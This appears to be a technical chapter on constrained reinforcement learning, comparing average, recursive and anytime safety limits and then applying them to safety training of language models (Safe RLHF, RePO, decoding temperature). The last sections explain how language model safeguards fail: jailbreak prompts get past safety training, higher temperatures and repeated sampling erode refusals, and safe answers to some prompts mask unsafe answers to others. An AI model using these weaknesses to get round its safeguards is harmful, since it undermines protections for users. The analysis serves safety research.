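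These results are encouraging for limits on effort or energy, where noise tends to add cost, but they provide less evidence about collisions. In the swimmer and hopper tests, the researchers averaged the deterministic results over the last 100 iterates, so errors in different iterates could cancel. An engineer should switch off the noise in the single policy to be deployed and measure its cost again.

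Training a deterministic policy directly would avoid the switch, but the policy would then depend on randomness in the environment to explore. Montenegro and colleagues describe one such method, by Rozada and colleagues. Its bound on the number of sample runs grows as $1/\varepsilon^{18}$.

### When the state serves as the coin

In some problems, deterministic policies can do as well as randomized ones. Feinberg and Piunovskiy proved this for problems without atoms, in which no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state or the next state. This can happen when the state is a continuous measurement, such as an exact position. If such a problem is discounted and has bounded rewards and costs, every policy has a deterministic counterpart that depends only on the current state and has the same expected reward and expected costs. The duality gap is also zero in this case.

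In the one-state example from Section 4, suppose the robot also reads a sensor whose value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and has no effect on anything. The reading replaces a coin flip, as the lamp did in the warehouse example. A policy that takes the risky action whenever the reading is below 0.3 is deterministic, yet its expected cost is 0.3, the same as that of the best stochastic policy.

If the reading does affect rewards and costs, the division must be more careful. For a single decision, a theorem by Lyapunov about dividing continuous quantities guarantees a suitable division for any number of costs. Feinberg and Piunovskiy's result covers whole sequences of decisions and assumes a fixed starting distribution. It does not apply to a robot that always starts at exactly the same dock, because that starting state is an atom.

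A policy of this kind does not make individual episodes safe. If the traveler from A to B goes slowly when the reading is below 0.6 and fast otherwise, the policy is deterministic and meets both limits on average, but every trip breaks one of them.

Such a policy also lacks most of the advantages people want from determinism. It might satisfy the wording of an aviation rule, but "the last digits of the sensor reading were low" explains a decision no better than a coin toss does. Ordinary software has the same loophole. A computer's random number generator usually applies a fixed rule to a stored number, and if that number counts as part of the state, every stochastic policy that uses the generator is deterministic.

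A requirement that a policy be deterministic must therefore specify what the policy may depend on. A reviewer can test whether a policy complies by changing only inputs that should not matter, such as the last digits of a measurement, and checking whether the action changes.

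## Limits that hold along every history

An average limit applies to the expectation at the start of an episode. Once an episode has gone wrong, the limit may not require the policy to keep risk low for the rest of it, whether or not the policy randomizes.

### Giving up after the first violation

In one simulation by Schmid and colleagues, a vehicle moves at constant speed while noise pushes it off course. The policy should minimize the sum of the vehicle's squared distances from a target over 20 steps, and the vehicle must stay out of an unsafe region throughout with a probability of at least 90%. The best policy avoids the unsafe region until noise pushes the vehicle into it. From then on, the policy no longer avoids the region and drives the vehicle through it.

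The policy does this because the limit counts unsafe episodes, not unsafe steps. The matching penalty is 12,645 per unsafe episode, however long the vehicle stays in the region. Schmid and colleagues compared this policy with a second one that is penalized 8,205 for every unsafe step, so it leaves the region as fast as it can. Both policies stay safe in 90% of runs, but the average control cost is 7,260 for the first and 7,580 for the second. The 4% reduction comes from episodes that already count as failures.

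The same thing happens in a fishery where the manager wants the largest catch over 100 periods, with at least a 75% probability that the stock never falls below 13 units. Below that level, the stock almost never recovers. Under the best policy, the manager fishes harder early on and, if the stock falls below 13 units, catches whatever is left. The catch is 130.13 units, compared with 121.69 under a policy that is penalized for every period the stock is below 13 units.

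The repeated penalty does not prevent irresponsible management either, because the manager can wait until few periods remain and then deliberately crash the stock, when only a few penalties can still follow. Repeated penalties can also favor the riskier of two policies. In a three-step episode, a policy with a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first step and staying so has an expected 0.3 unsafe steps. A policy with a 20% chance of becoming unsafe at the last step has an expected 0.2. The penalty therefore favors the second policy, although it is twice as likely to become unsafe.

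Schmid and colleagues conclude that a limit on the probability of failure suits systems that return to the same starting state after a fixed time, repeat the task very many times, and lose nothing more from violations after the first. A fishery does not meet these conditions, because nobody restocks the lake after a crash.

### A plan that relies on its safer branches

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a related fault in problems where the decision maker cannot see the state directly and must act on probabilities. In its example, a rover must leave a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A offers more reward, but it is rocky with probability 1/2, and rocks do wheel damage of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected damage is 5. Before choosing, the rover takes a sensor reading that is correct 80%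 of the time.

The expected damage in tunnel A is 8 if the reading indicates rocks and 2 otherwise. The two readings are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A gives an expected damage of exactly 5. The best plan therefore sends the rover into A even when the reading indicates rocks, although B is open and harmless. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The plan is deterministic, so forbidding randomization would not prevent it.

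Replanning after the reading would send the rover into B, but it can reduce the reward. In a simplified version of the problem, the best plan under the average limit earns 12, and a cautious plan earns 10. A rover that replanned at every step earned only 6.12, because it started on the route from the 12-reward plan, then abandoned the part of that plan that would have earned the reward.

Ho and colleagues instead require the limit to hold again at every history, meaning every sequence of actions and observations that the policy can produce. Without discounting, their recursive constraint is

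$$\underbrace{C(h)}_{\text{cost so far}}+\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{cost still to come}\mid h\big]\;\le\; d\qquad\text{for every history } h \text{ that } \pi \text{ can reach.}$$

After a reading that indicates rocks, tunnel A would bring the left side to 8, so the rover must take B. The expected damage at the start falls from 5 to 1.

The constraint does not cap the damage in a single run. Past steps count at the damage the rover expected when it acted, so a hidden rock can still do damage of 10. Ho and colleagues chose this deliberately because they consider a worst-case limit too conservative when the state is hidden. A rover with no sensor may enter A every time, since its expected damage is 5 and no reading ever changes that estimate. Oddly, installing a sensor forces it to give up reward in half of its runs, so an engineer judged on reward might prefer not to install one.

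If the state is visible and every action has a known cost, the total cost is known at the end of an episode, so no averaging is needed. The recursive constraint then requires every possible run to have a total cost of at most $d$, which is an almost-sure limit, meaning that it holds with probability one.

### Why randomizing no longer pays

Under an average limit, a mixture can beat every acceptable deterministic policy only if at least one of its components exceeds the limit. The recursive constraint rules out such components. The following argument adapts the proof by Ho and colleagues to episodes with a fixed number of steps:

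1. Take a policy that meets the constraint and draws between several actions at some history $h$. For each of these actions, define a component that always takes it at $h$ and otherwise behaves like the original policy.
2. Every history that continues from $h$ records which action the policy took there. Only one component can reach it, and from there on that component behaves like the original policy, which meets the constraint. So each component meets the constraint at every later history that it can reach.
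3. At $h$ itself, the cost so far plus the expected cost to come is an average of the same quantity over the possible next histories. None of these values exceeds $d$, so their average does not either. The same reasoning covers the histories before $h$.
4. Every component is therefore acceptable. The original policy's expected reward from $h$ is a weighted average of the components' rewards, so the best component earns at least as much. Use that component outright, and repeat the argument at every other history where the policy still draws.

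An average limit checks only the start of the episode. No later check catches a component that exceeds the limit, so step 2 fails.

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, reach the same conclusion for problems where the real transitions may differ from the model and the limit must hold for the worst transitions in a given set. Suppose a policy mixes a safe action with one that would exceed the limit, so that their average is acceptable. Whenever the policy takes the unsafe action, the worst transitions can lead to a state at the next step where the limit no longer holds. Every action the policy might take must therefore be safe, and it may as well always take the best safe action.

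The stricter requirement can greatly reduce expected reward. In one of Ganguly and Ghosh's examples, restated in terms of costs, a risky action leads with equal probability to a state with a reward of 1 and no cost, or to a state with no reward and a cost of 1. The alternative action has no reward and no cost. With a limit of 1/2, the risky action meets the average limit and has an expected reward of 1/2. The recursive constraint rules out the risky action, leaving only the alternative and a reward of 0.

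Randomizing can be useless for a simpler reason when a policy needs resources that it doesn't use up. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2006) describes a delivery company with a budget of 8. A truck costs 2, a forklift 3 and a mechanic 4, so the company cannot afford all three. The company must pay the full 4 for the mechanic even if its policy needs one with a probability of only one in a thousand. Adding an action to the policy's random choices never reduces what the company has to buy, so a deterministic policy can always do as well as a randomized one.

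### The remaining allowance as part of the state

To keep every run within a limit, a policy has to know how much it has already spent. The usual method adds the remaining allowance to the state. It starts at the limit and falls by the cost of each step:

$$b_1=d,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t-c_t.$$

An almost-sure limit on the total requires the allowance to be at least zero at the end of every possible run. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the stricter requirement that it never be negative at any step:

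$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le d\;\text{ for every step } k\Big)=1.$$

If costs are never negative, the allowance can only fall, and the two limits are the same. They differ when the policy can regain some of the allowance, for example by recharging a battery.

Suppose a delivery robot may use 11 units of energy per trip. The way to a junction takes 2 units in calm weather and 6 in wind, with equal probability. From the junction, the robot has three options:

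- The direct road uses 8 units and earns 10.
- The road past a charger uses 8 units, then restores 4, and earns 7.
- The slow road uses 4 units and earns 4.

With no limit, the robot would always take the direct road, earning 10 and using 12 units on average.

| Limit of 11 units | After calm | After wind | Expected reward | Reward given up | Best reward if the policy sees only the junction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
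| On average | Direct | Direct half the time, otherwise charger | 9.25 | 0.75 | 9.25 |
| Almost surely, at the end | Direct | Charger | 8.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| At any time | Direct | Slow | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Under the average limit, one trip in four uses 14 units. The robot could also ignore the weather and take the direct road on three trips in four. This policy has the same expected reward and energy use, but it exceeds 11 units on three trips in eight.

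The right limit depends on what the 11 units stand for. If they are an energy bill due after the trip, only the final total matters. If they are the battery's capacity, a robot that needs 14 units to reach the charger will run out before it gets there. McMahan and Zhu make the same point about a car, which cannot run on fuel it expects to buy later.

The last column shows the benefit of including the remaining allowance in the state. A policy based only on the junction has to choose a road that is safe in either weather. With the allowance in the state, the policy can choose a road based on whether the robot arrives with 9 or 5 units left. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) argues that, for damage counted in whole units, the remaining allowance is the only information about the past that the policy needs.

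When the model is known, a planner can work backwards from the end and keep only safe actions. For an almost-sure limit, an action is safe if every state it can lead to still has a safe action with the remaining allowance. For an anytime limit, the action must also leave the allowance at zero or above. The planner can then use ordinary methods for unconstrained problems to find the best policy among the safe actions.

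With neural networks, the allowance becomes an additional input. *Saute RL* (2022) removes the constraint and changes the training objective so that a negative allowance is infinitely bad. A trained policy can then also start with different allowances. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, analyze finite penalties. If $R^*$ is the best reward without a limit and $R_{\text{safe}}$ the best reward when no run may exceed the limit, they prove that a penalty per unit of cost of at least

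$$\frac{R^*-R_{\text{safe}}}{\alpha\,d}$$

keeps the probability of exceeding the limit at or below $\alpha$. The penalty applies to the whole cost of any run that exceeds the limit.

The theorem does not allow negative costs, so we leave out the charger. The robot then earns 10 with no limit and 7 if no trip may exceed the limit. For $\alpha=1\%$, the formula gives a penalty of about 27 per unit. This is safe but can be far higher than necessary. Here, any penalty above 0.43 makes the slow road better in wind, because the direct road then uses 14 units and earns only 6 more. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, which a neural network may not do. In practice, Jiang and colleagues start with a high penalty and reduce it by 5% whenever the costliest recent episode was within the limit, down to a fixed minimum.

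*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) argues that the allowance is often crucial under average limits too. Tracking the allowance in the state therefore doesn't guarantee that every run meets the limit. Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm tracks it but requires only an average to meet the limit at each decision, so the algorithm may still randomize between two actions, and its guarantee covers the expected total. They also describe a variant that keeps every run within the limit, but it requires knowing every state that an action can lead to. An estimate from data can miss a rare state, since a next state with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples.

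### The price of a stricter limit

Ho and colleagues compared their recursive constraint with CGCP, an existing algorithm for average limits. In Tunnels, the rover chooses between tunnels as in the cave example, and in RockSample it collects rocks of uncertain value on a grid. A violation here means the remaining allowance became negative at some point in the run.

| Problem | Reward, average limit | Runs with a violation | Reward, recursive constraint | Runs with a violation |
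| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 10.43 | 51% | 6.52 | 0 |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 11.98 | 41% | 11.77 | 0 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 10.78 | 36% | 6.61 | 0 |
| Tunnels | 1.61 | 50% | 1.03 | 0 |

The recursive constraint reduced the reward by more than a third in three of the problems and by 2% in the fourth. Part of the loss may come from the new algorithm, which had five minutes per problem, rather than from the constraint. With a limit too loose to matter, the algorithm earned 14.9 on RockSample with seven rocks, while a standard method for unconstrained problems earned 23.9 in the same time.

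The allowance also enlarges the state space. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) notes that the learner has to find out what is safe separately for each remaining allowance. If a machine may suffer up to 20 units of damage, each state has 21 versions. With two such limits, it has 441. For costs that can take any value, Ganguly and Ghosh round the allowance to a grid. With 100 steps and a permitted error of 1, their formula gives about 60,000 levels. The extra levels slow the computation but hardly increase the data needed, because the same observed transitions can be used for every level.

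Planning also becomes computationally harder. A linear program solves the average problem efficiently, but McMahan and Zhu prove that the anytime problem is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. The knapsack problem from Section 6 is a special case. With two limits, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard. The problem remains manageable if, for example, costs are small whole numbers, because the running total then takes few values. Otherwise, rounding can give an efficient algorithm if single costs are not too large, but the resulting policy may slightly exceed the limit.

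The most serious difficulty is that there may be no acceptable policy. If the robot's limit is 10 units, it can still take the slow road after a windy start and use exactly 10. At 9.99 units, no policy meets the anytime limit. Under the average limit, the same change lowers the best reward only from 8.50 to 8.49. McMahan and Zhu show that such jumps are typical, because the best value under an anytime limit is a discontinuous function of costs and limits. An engineer who measures energy use with an error of 1% may not know whether any policy meets the limit.

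Random disturbances can also make an almost-sure limit impossible for any policy to meet. Schmid and colleagues point out that, under mild assumptions, a system that runs forever eventually leaves its safe region with probability one. In the warehouse from Section 1, an almost-sure limit of 0.1 hard stops forbids the short aisle and lowers the reward from 14 to 12. If the long aisle had even a one-in-a-million chance of a hard stop, no policy could meet the limit.

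### Harms that suit an average limit

An average limit is still better for harms that add up over many episodes and that savings elsewhere can offset, such as energy bills, emissions, wear on machines or waiting times. A courier company that wants to keep its yearly energy use down gains little by applying the same limit to each trip. In the example, that would lower the reward per trip from 9.25 to 8.5 and reduce average energy use only from 11 units to 10.

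Rare accidents also need a limit on a probability or an expected number if no policy can rule them out. The limit should leave the policy a reason to be careful after the first accident, for example by counting every person hurt and not just whether anyone was. An engineer could also limit the expected number of future accidents at every history, ignoring past ones. Randomizing can again be useful under such a rule. Before the second warehouse trip, a fair coin toss between the aisles gives an expected 0.1 hard stops, which meets a limit of 0.1. Once the robot has chosen the short aisle and completed the trip, no later check counts that choice against it.

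An anytime limit suits quantities with a hard threshold, such as the charge in a battery or the temperature of a motor, as long as the system can always respond in time. Many systems need both average and anytime limits. For example, a delivery robot can have an average limit on its delays and an anytime limit on its battery. Jiang and colleagues extend their method to such combinations by tracking each cost separately.

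## Average safety limits in language model training

An early and influential method for training language models under a safety constraint limits the average harmfulness of a model's answers, even though a harmless answer to one user does not make up for a harmful answer to another. In constrained MDP terms, the user's prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or part of a word) the model adds is an action, and the finished response is an episode. The model is a stochastic policy because it normally draws its tokens at random.

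### From every response to the average response

Developers commonly refine language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately and mark each response as safe or unsafe. They used these judgments to train a reward model $R(x,y)$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C(x,y)$ for harm, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The cost is meant to be positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one.

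They first wrote the constraint for every response:

$$C(x,y)\le0\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \text{ that the model can give.}$$

They then replaced it with a limit on the expected cost,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le d,$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of training prompts. Their reason was practical. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible response is safe, but an expected cost has the same form as the expected reward. They set the limit to 0 in the first of three training rounds and to −3 in the other two, and described it as a way to control the probability of harmful responses.

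The limit controls this probability only loosely, because costs can be negative. If no response costs less than $-B$, then $C+B$ is never negative, and Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(C>0)\le\frac{B+d}{B}.$$

With $B=20$ and a limit of −3, up to 85% of responses could be unsafe. The inequality gives no bound if the limit is 0.

Safe RLHF uses a primal-dual method that adjusts the Lagrange multiplier based on a moving average of recent costs. Human annotators judged 53.08% of responses from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of responses from the model after the third round of training. The limit on expected cost does not by itself guarantee such a low rate.

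### Compensation between prompts

Written out, the expected cost is

$$\sum_x \mathcal D(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,C(x,y).$$

The inner sum averages over the model's random choice of tokens, and the outer sum averages over prompts. A model that always gave the same response to the same prompt would still have its cost averaged over prompts. Prompts are part of the environment's randomness, but the model reads each prompt before responding, so it could in principle respond safely to every one.

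Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, the model's responses to them cost +2 and −4, and the limit is 0. The expected cost is

$$\tfrac12\times2+\tfrac12\times(-4)=-1,$$

which meets the limit, although everyone who sends the first prompt receives an unsafe response. Once the average is below the limit, the multiplier falls, so training puts less weight on safety and more on helpfulness. Lowering the second cost from −4 to −8 would improve the average to −3 without helping anyone who sends the first prompt.

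Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". Errors cancel between prompts, whereas in primal-dual training they cancel between iterates. They showed this on a set of prompts where Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF did not make the model safer on these prompts.

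Their remedy is to replace each cost by its positive part, $[C]_+=\max\{C,0\}$, before averaging. In the example, this gives

$$\tfrac12\times2+\tfrac12\times0=1,$$

which exceeds 0, so the model fails. A safe response now counts as 0, however low its cost, and cannot offset an unsafe one. The average of the positive parts is 0 only if the model gives unsafe responses with probability zero.

This works only if the limit is exactly 0. If developers allowed an average positive part of 0.1, a model could meet the limit even if one response in a thousand had a cost of 100.

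### Rectified Policy Optimization

The method that Peng and colleagues built on this change, Rectified Policy Optimization or RePO, solves

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[[C(x,y)]_+\big].$$

The middle term, common in RLHF, penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the model gives any unsafe responses, the last expectation is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ can make the total arbitrarily low, so the best policy has to be safe on every prompt.

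No policy can have an average positive part below 0, so the Slater condition fails, and $\lambda$ need not settle at a finite value that balances reward and cost. Peng and colleagues treat it as a penalty that never falls. Each update has three steps:

1. The model responds to a batch of prompts, and the cost model divides the responses into safe and unsafe ones.
2. For safe responses, training considers only the reward. For unsafe ones, it weighs reward against cost, using $(\text{reward}-\lambda\times\text{cost})/(1+\lambda)$.
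3. The penalty rises in proportion to the batch's average positive part, up to a cap:
$$\lambda_{t+1}=\min\big\{\lambda_{\max},\;\lambda_t+\alpha\,\overline{[C]_+}\big\}.$$

For Alpaca-7B, the penalty started at 1, $\alpha$ was 0.1 and the cap was 15. If the positive part averaged 1, the penalty would reach the cap after 140 updates. The cap keeps training manageable, but a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty, so the safety guarantee no longer holds exactly.

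Peng and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. They trained both on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Dai and colleagues released, with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They used the cost model to evaluate responses to test prompts from the same dataset, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to evaluate responses to a mostly different set of prompts. The limit for Safe RLHF was 0.

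| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B | None for safety | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None for safety | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

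Safe RLHF met its average safety limit by a wide margin on both models, yet 9% of Alpaca's responses and 23% of Llama's were unsafe. RePO was also slightly more helpful, raising the average reward by 1.01 on Alpaca and 0.16 on Llama, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71 and 1.20.

The Alpaca results are the better evidence for the positive part, because the two methods had similar average costs there but RePO left fewer than half as many unsafe responses. On Llama, RePO's average cost was also much lower, so a stricter limit might have brought Safe RLHF closer. Neither method made every response safe, and the gap between the two judges is larger than the gap between the two methods. Any kind of limit also depends on the accuracy of its cost model.

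### Later limits that still apply to an average

The average cost measured on a finite sample may differ from the true expected cost. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this by training with a safety margin and then testing the model on held-out prompts. If the upper confidence bound on the expected cost exceeds the limit, the procedure returns no model. They prove that, if the test average is normally distributed, the expected cost of any model the procedure returns meets the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$.

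As with the guarantees in Section 3, this is not the probability that a response is safe. Suppose the test in the two-prompt example includes 20 responses, ten with a cost of +2 and ten with a cost of −4. With $\delta=0.1$, the upper bound on the expected cost is about −0.09, so the model passes, although half of its responses are unsafe. More test data would only make the developer more certain that the average is −1.

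In 30 trials with a small model and $\delta=0.1$, the procedure never returned a model whose expected cost exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of no failures in 30 trials would be only 4%, so the result supports the theorem.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty and maximize

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big[J_c(\pi)-d\big]_+.$$

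They take the positive part after averaging, not before. In the two-prompt example, the average is −1 and its positive part is 0, so the model receives no penalty. The authors acknowledge enforcing safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". They argue that a constraint on every response would require optimizing against the worst violation, which makes training brittle. RePO avoids optimizing against the worst violation by averaging the positive parts, although in practice it does not make every response safe.

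The fixed penalty does help with a different problem, the tie at the critical multiplier. In the warehouse, any ordinary multiplier above 20 rules out the short aisle. With a penalty of 25 on only the excess above 0.1 hard stops, the best choice is to take the short aisle with probability 1/4, which is also the best policy within the limit. Below the limit there is no penalty, and above it the penalty for each extra hard stop is larger than the reward gained.

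The violation can be bounded even when the critical value is unknown. The best policy under the penalty scores at least as well as the best policy within the limit, which incurs no penalty, so the first policy's penalty cannot exceed its extra reward over the second. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a penalty coefficient of $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ therefore keeps the excess at or below $\varepsilon$. Pandit and colleagues state the same condition for rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, but the extra reward can then be twice as large, so the condition should be $\lambda\ge 2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, which is hard to verify for a language model.

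Their cost model also limits how much safe responses can offset unsafe ones. It scores each response between 0 and 1, so even a very safe response cannot lower the average by much. With a limit of 0.1 on the average, at most 20% of responses can score above 0.5.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and adjust how the system selects responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates one multiplier from a small set of calibration prompts. For each new prompt, the model generates several responses, and the system returns the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$. As with the entropy term in Section 5, a penalty for departing from the original model gives each multiplier a single best policy. The expected cost of this policy never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a simple search finds the right value.

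For Llama 3.2-3B, the search gave a value of 0.6. With smaller values, the model exceeded the limit, and larger values reduced helpfulness more than necessary. Safe RLHF still achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, but it requires retraining.

The guarantee again concerns expected cost, and it applies when the system selects among complete responses. For methods that adjust each token as the model writes, the multiplier is only a heuristic. All prompts share one multiplier, so safe responses to some prompts can still compensate for unsafe responses to others. If every candidate for a prompt is unsafe, the system returns an unsafe response.

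### Limits on the distribution of costs

A limit can also cover more of the distribution than its average. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the trained model's costs with those of a reference model, usually the version before safety training. Sort each model's costs from lowest to highest, and let $Q(q)$ be the cost at position $q$, so that $Q(0.9)$ is the cost that 90% of responses do not exceed. The constraint is

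$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big[Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big]_+\,dq\ge\kappa.$$

It requires a total improvement of at least $\kappa$, and the weights $w(q)$ determine which parts of the distribution matter most.

Because of the positive part, the constraint counts improvements but ignores deterioration. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have a cost of −4 and half +2, while the trained model's costs are −20 and +8. With equal weights, the improvement in the lower half counts as $\tfrac12\times16=8$, so the model passes with $\kappa=5$, although its unsafe responses have become much worse. The model would fail if all the weight were on the upper half.

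Chittepu and colleagues prove that the weighted average cost falls by at least $\kappa$ if no part of the distribution gets worse. They report that any worsening typically approaches zero by the end of training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

The distribution also pools costs across all prompts. If two equally common prompts swapped costs, so that one became safe and the other unsafe, the distribution would not change. The constraint therefore gives no guarantee for any particular prompt.

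In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, 93% of responses were safe under Safe RLHF, 92% under the new constraint with equal weights, and 97% with all the weight on the highest costs. The gain seems to come from emphasizing the worst responses rather than from comparing distributions. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, a language model judged the version with all the weight on the highest costs less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%; the rest were ties. This difference is not convincing, because the rates varied by about seven percentage points between training runs.

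### Temperature and most-likely decoding

A limit that holds for one way of choosing tokens may fail for another. A language model gives each possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$, and the system draws that token with probability proportional to

$$e^{z_v/T},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. As the temperature approaches zero, the system always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Each setting produces a different policy with its own expected cost.

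Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses a harmful request, and that the model refuses 90% of the time at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 changes the odds of refusal from 9:1 to 3:1, so the model complies in 25% of cases instead of 10%.

Greedy decoding can also break a limit, just as always taking the more likely action did in Section 5. A model that complies with probability 0.6, at a cost of +2, and otherwise refuses, at a cost of −4, has an expected cost of −0.4. With greedy decoding it always complies, so its cost is always +2.

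Dai and colleagues trained on responses sampled at temperature 1.2 but used greedy decoding to plot the resulting models' rewards and costs. The plots therefore don't show whether the trained policy met its limit at the training temperature.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured the effect of a high temperature on seven models and 2,650 prompts. At a temperature of 2, the models still gave a coherent refusal in 91.9% of cases where they had refused under greedy decoding. When the researchers drew ten responses per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding received at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. Some of these prompts were harmless, so not every response that replaced a refusal was harmful.

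The proposed remedy first checks whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding. If so, the system returns that refusal. Otherwise, it samples as usual. This preserved 98.3% of refusals on average. It does not help when the model already answers a harmful prompt under greedy decoding.

An average can also improve while individual responses become less predictable. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, each at four temperatures with five random seeds. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 settings.

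At a temperature of 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts received different labels with different seeds, and at a temperature of 1 the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. Yet the average compliance rate was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the models may have produced more incoherent text at that setting. The label changes at a temperature of 0, where decoding is greedy, probably came from small differences in computer arithmetic and inconsistent judging.

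### A different mix of prompts

A change in the mix of prompts can break a limit, like the change in starting states in Section 2. In the two-prompt example, let $q$ be the share of users who send the first prompt. The expected cost is

$$2q-4(1-q)=6q-4.$$

The model therefore meets a limit of 0 only if $q$ is at most 2/3. A developer could also lower the average to −3.4 by reducing the first prompt's share of the training set to 10%, without making any response safer. A limit of 0 on the average positive part does not depend on these shares, because any unsafe response to a prompt that occurs violates it. But it does not guarantee safe responses to prompts that never appeared in training.

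Dai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts before each training round. They adjusted the shares of ordinary prompts, safety prompts that the model already handled, and safety prompts that it did not. From the second round, they also added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses. The limit was −3 in both the second and third rounds, but it applied to an average over a different mix of prompts each time.

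The high-confidence guarantee explicitly assumes that prompts in use have the same distribution as those in training. The inference-time method has a similar weakness, because its multiplier depends on the calibration prompts. The method's paper suggests recomputing the multiplier on many random resamples of these prompts and using one of the higher values. This guards against an unrepresentative sample but not new kinds of prompts.

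Pandit and colleagues tested such a change with 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. According to their own cost model, the model trained with Safe RLHF responded unsafely to 98 of them, and the model trained with their method to 14. Both trained models had mostly given safe and helpful responses to ordinary prompts.

Someone who wants a harmful response will not choose prompts in the proportions used for training, and can send the same prompt repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing one, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.
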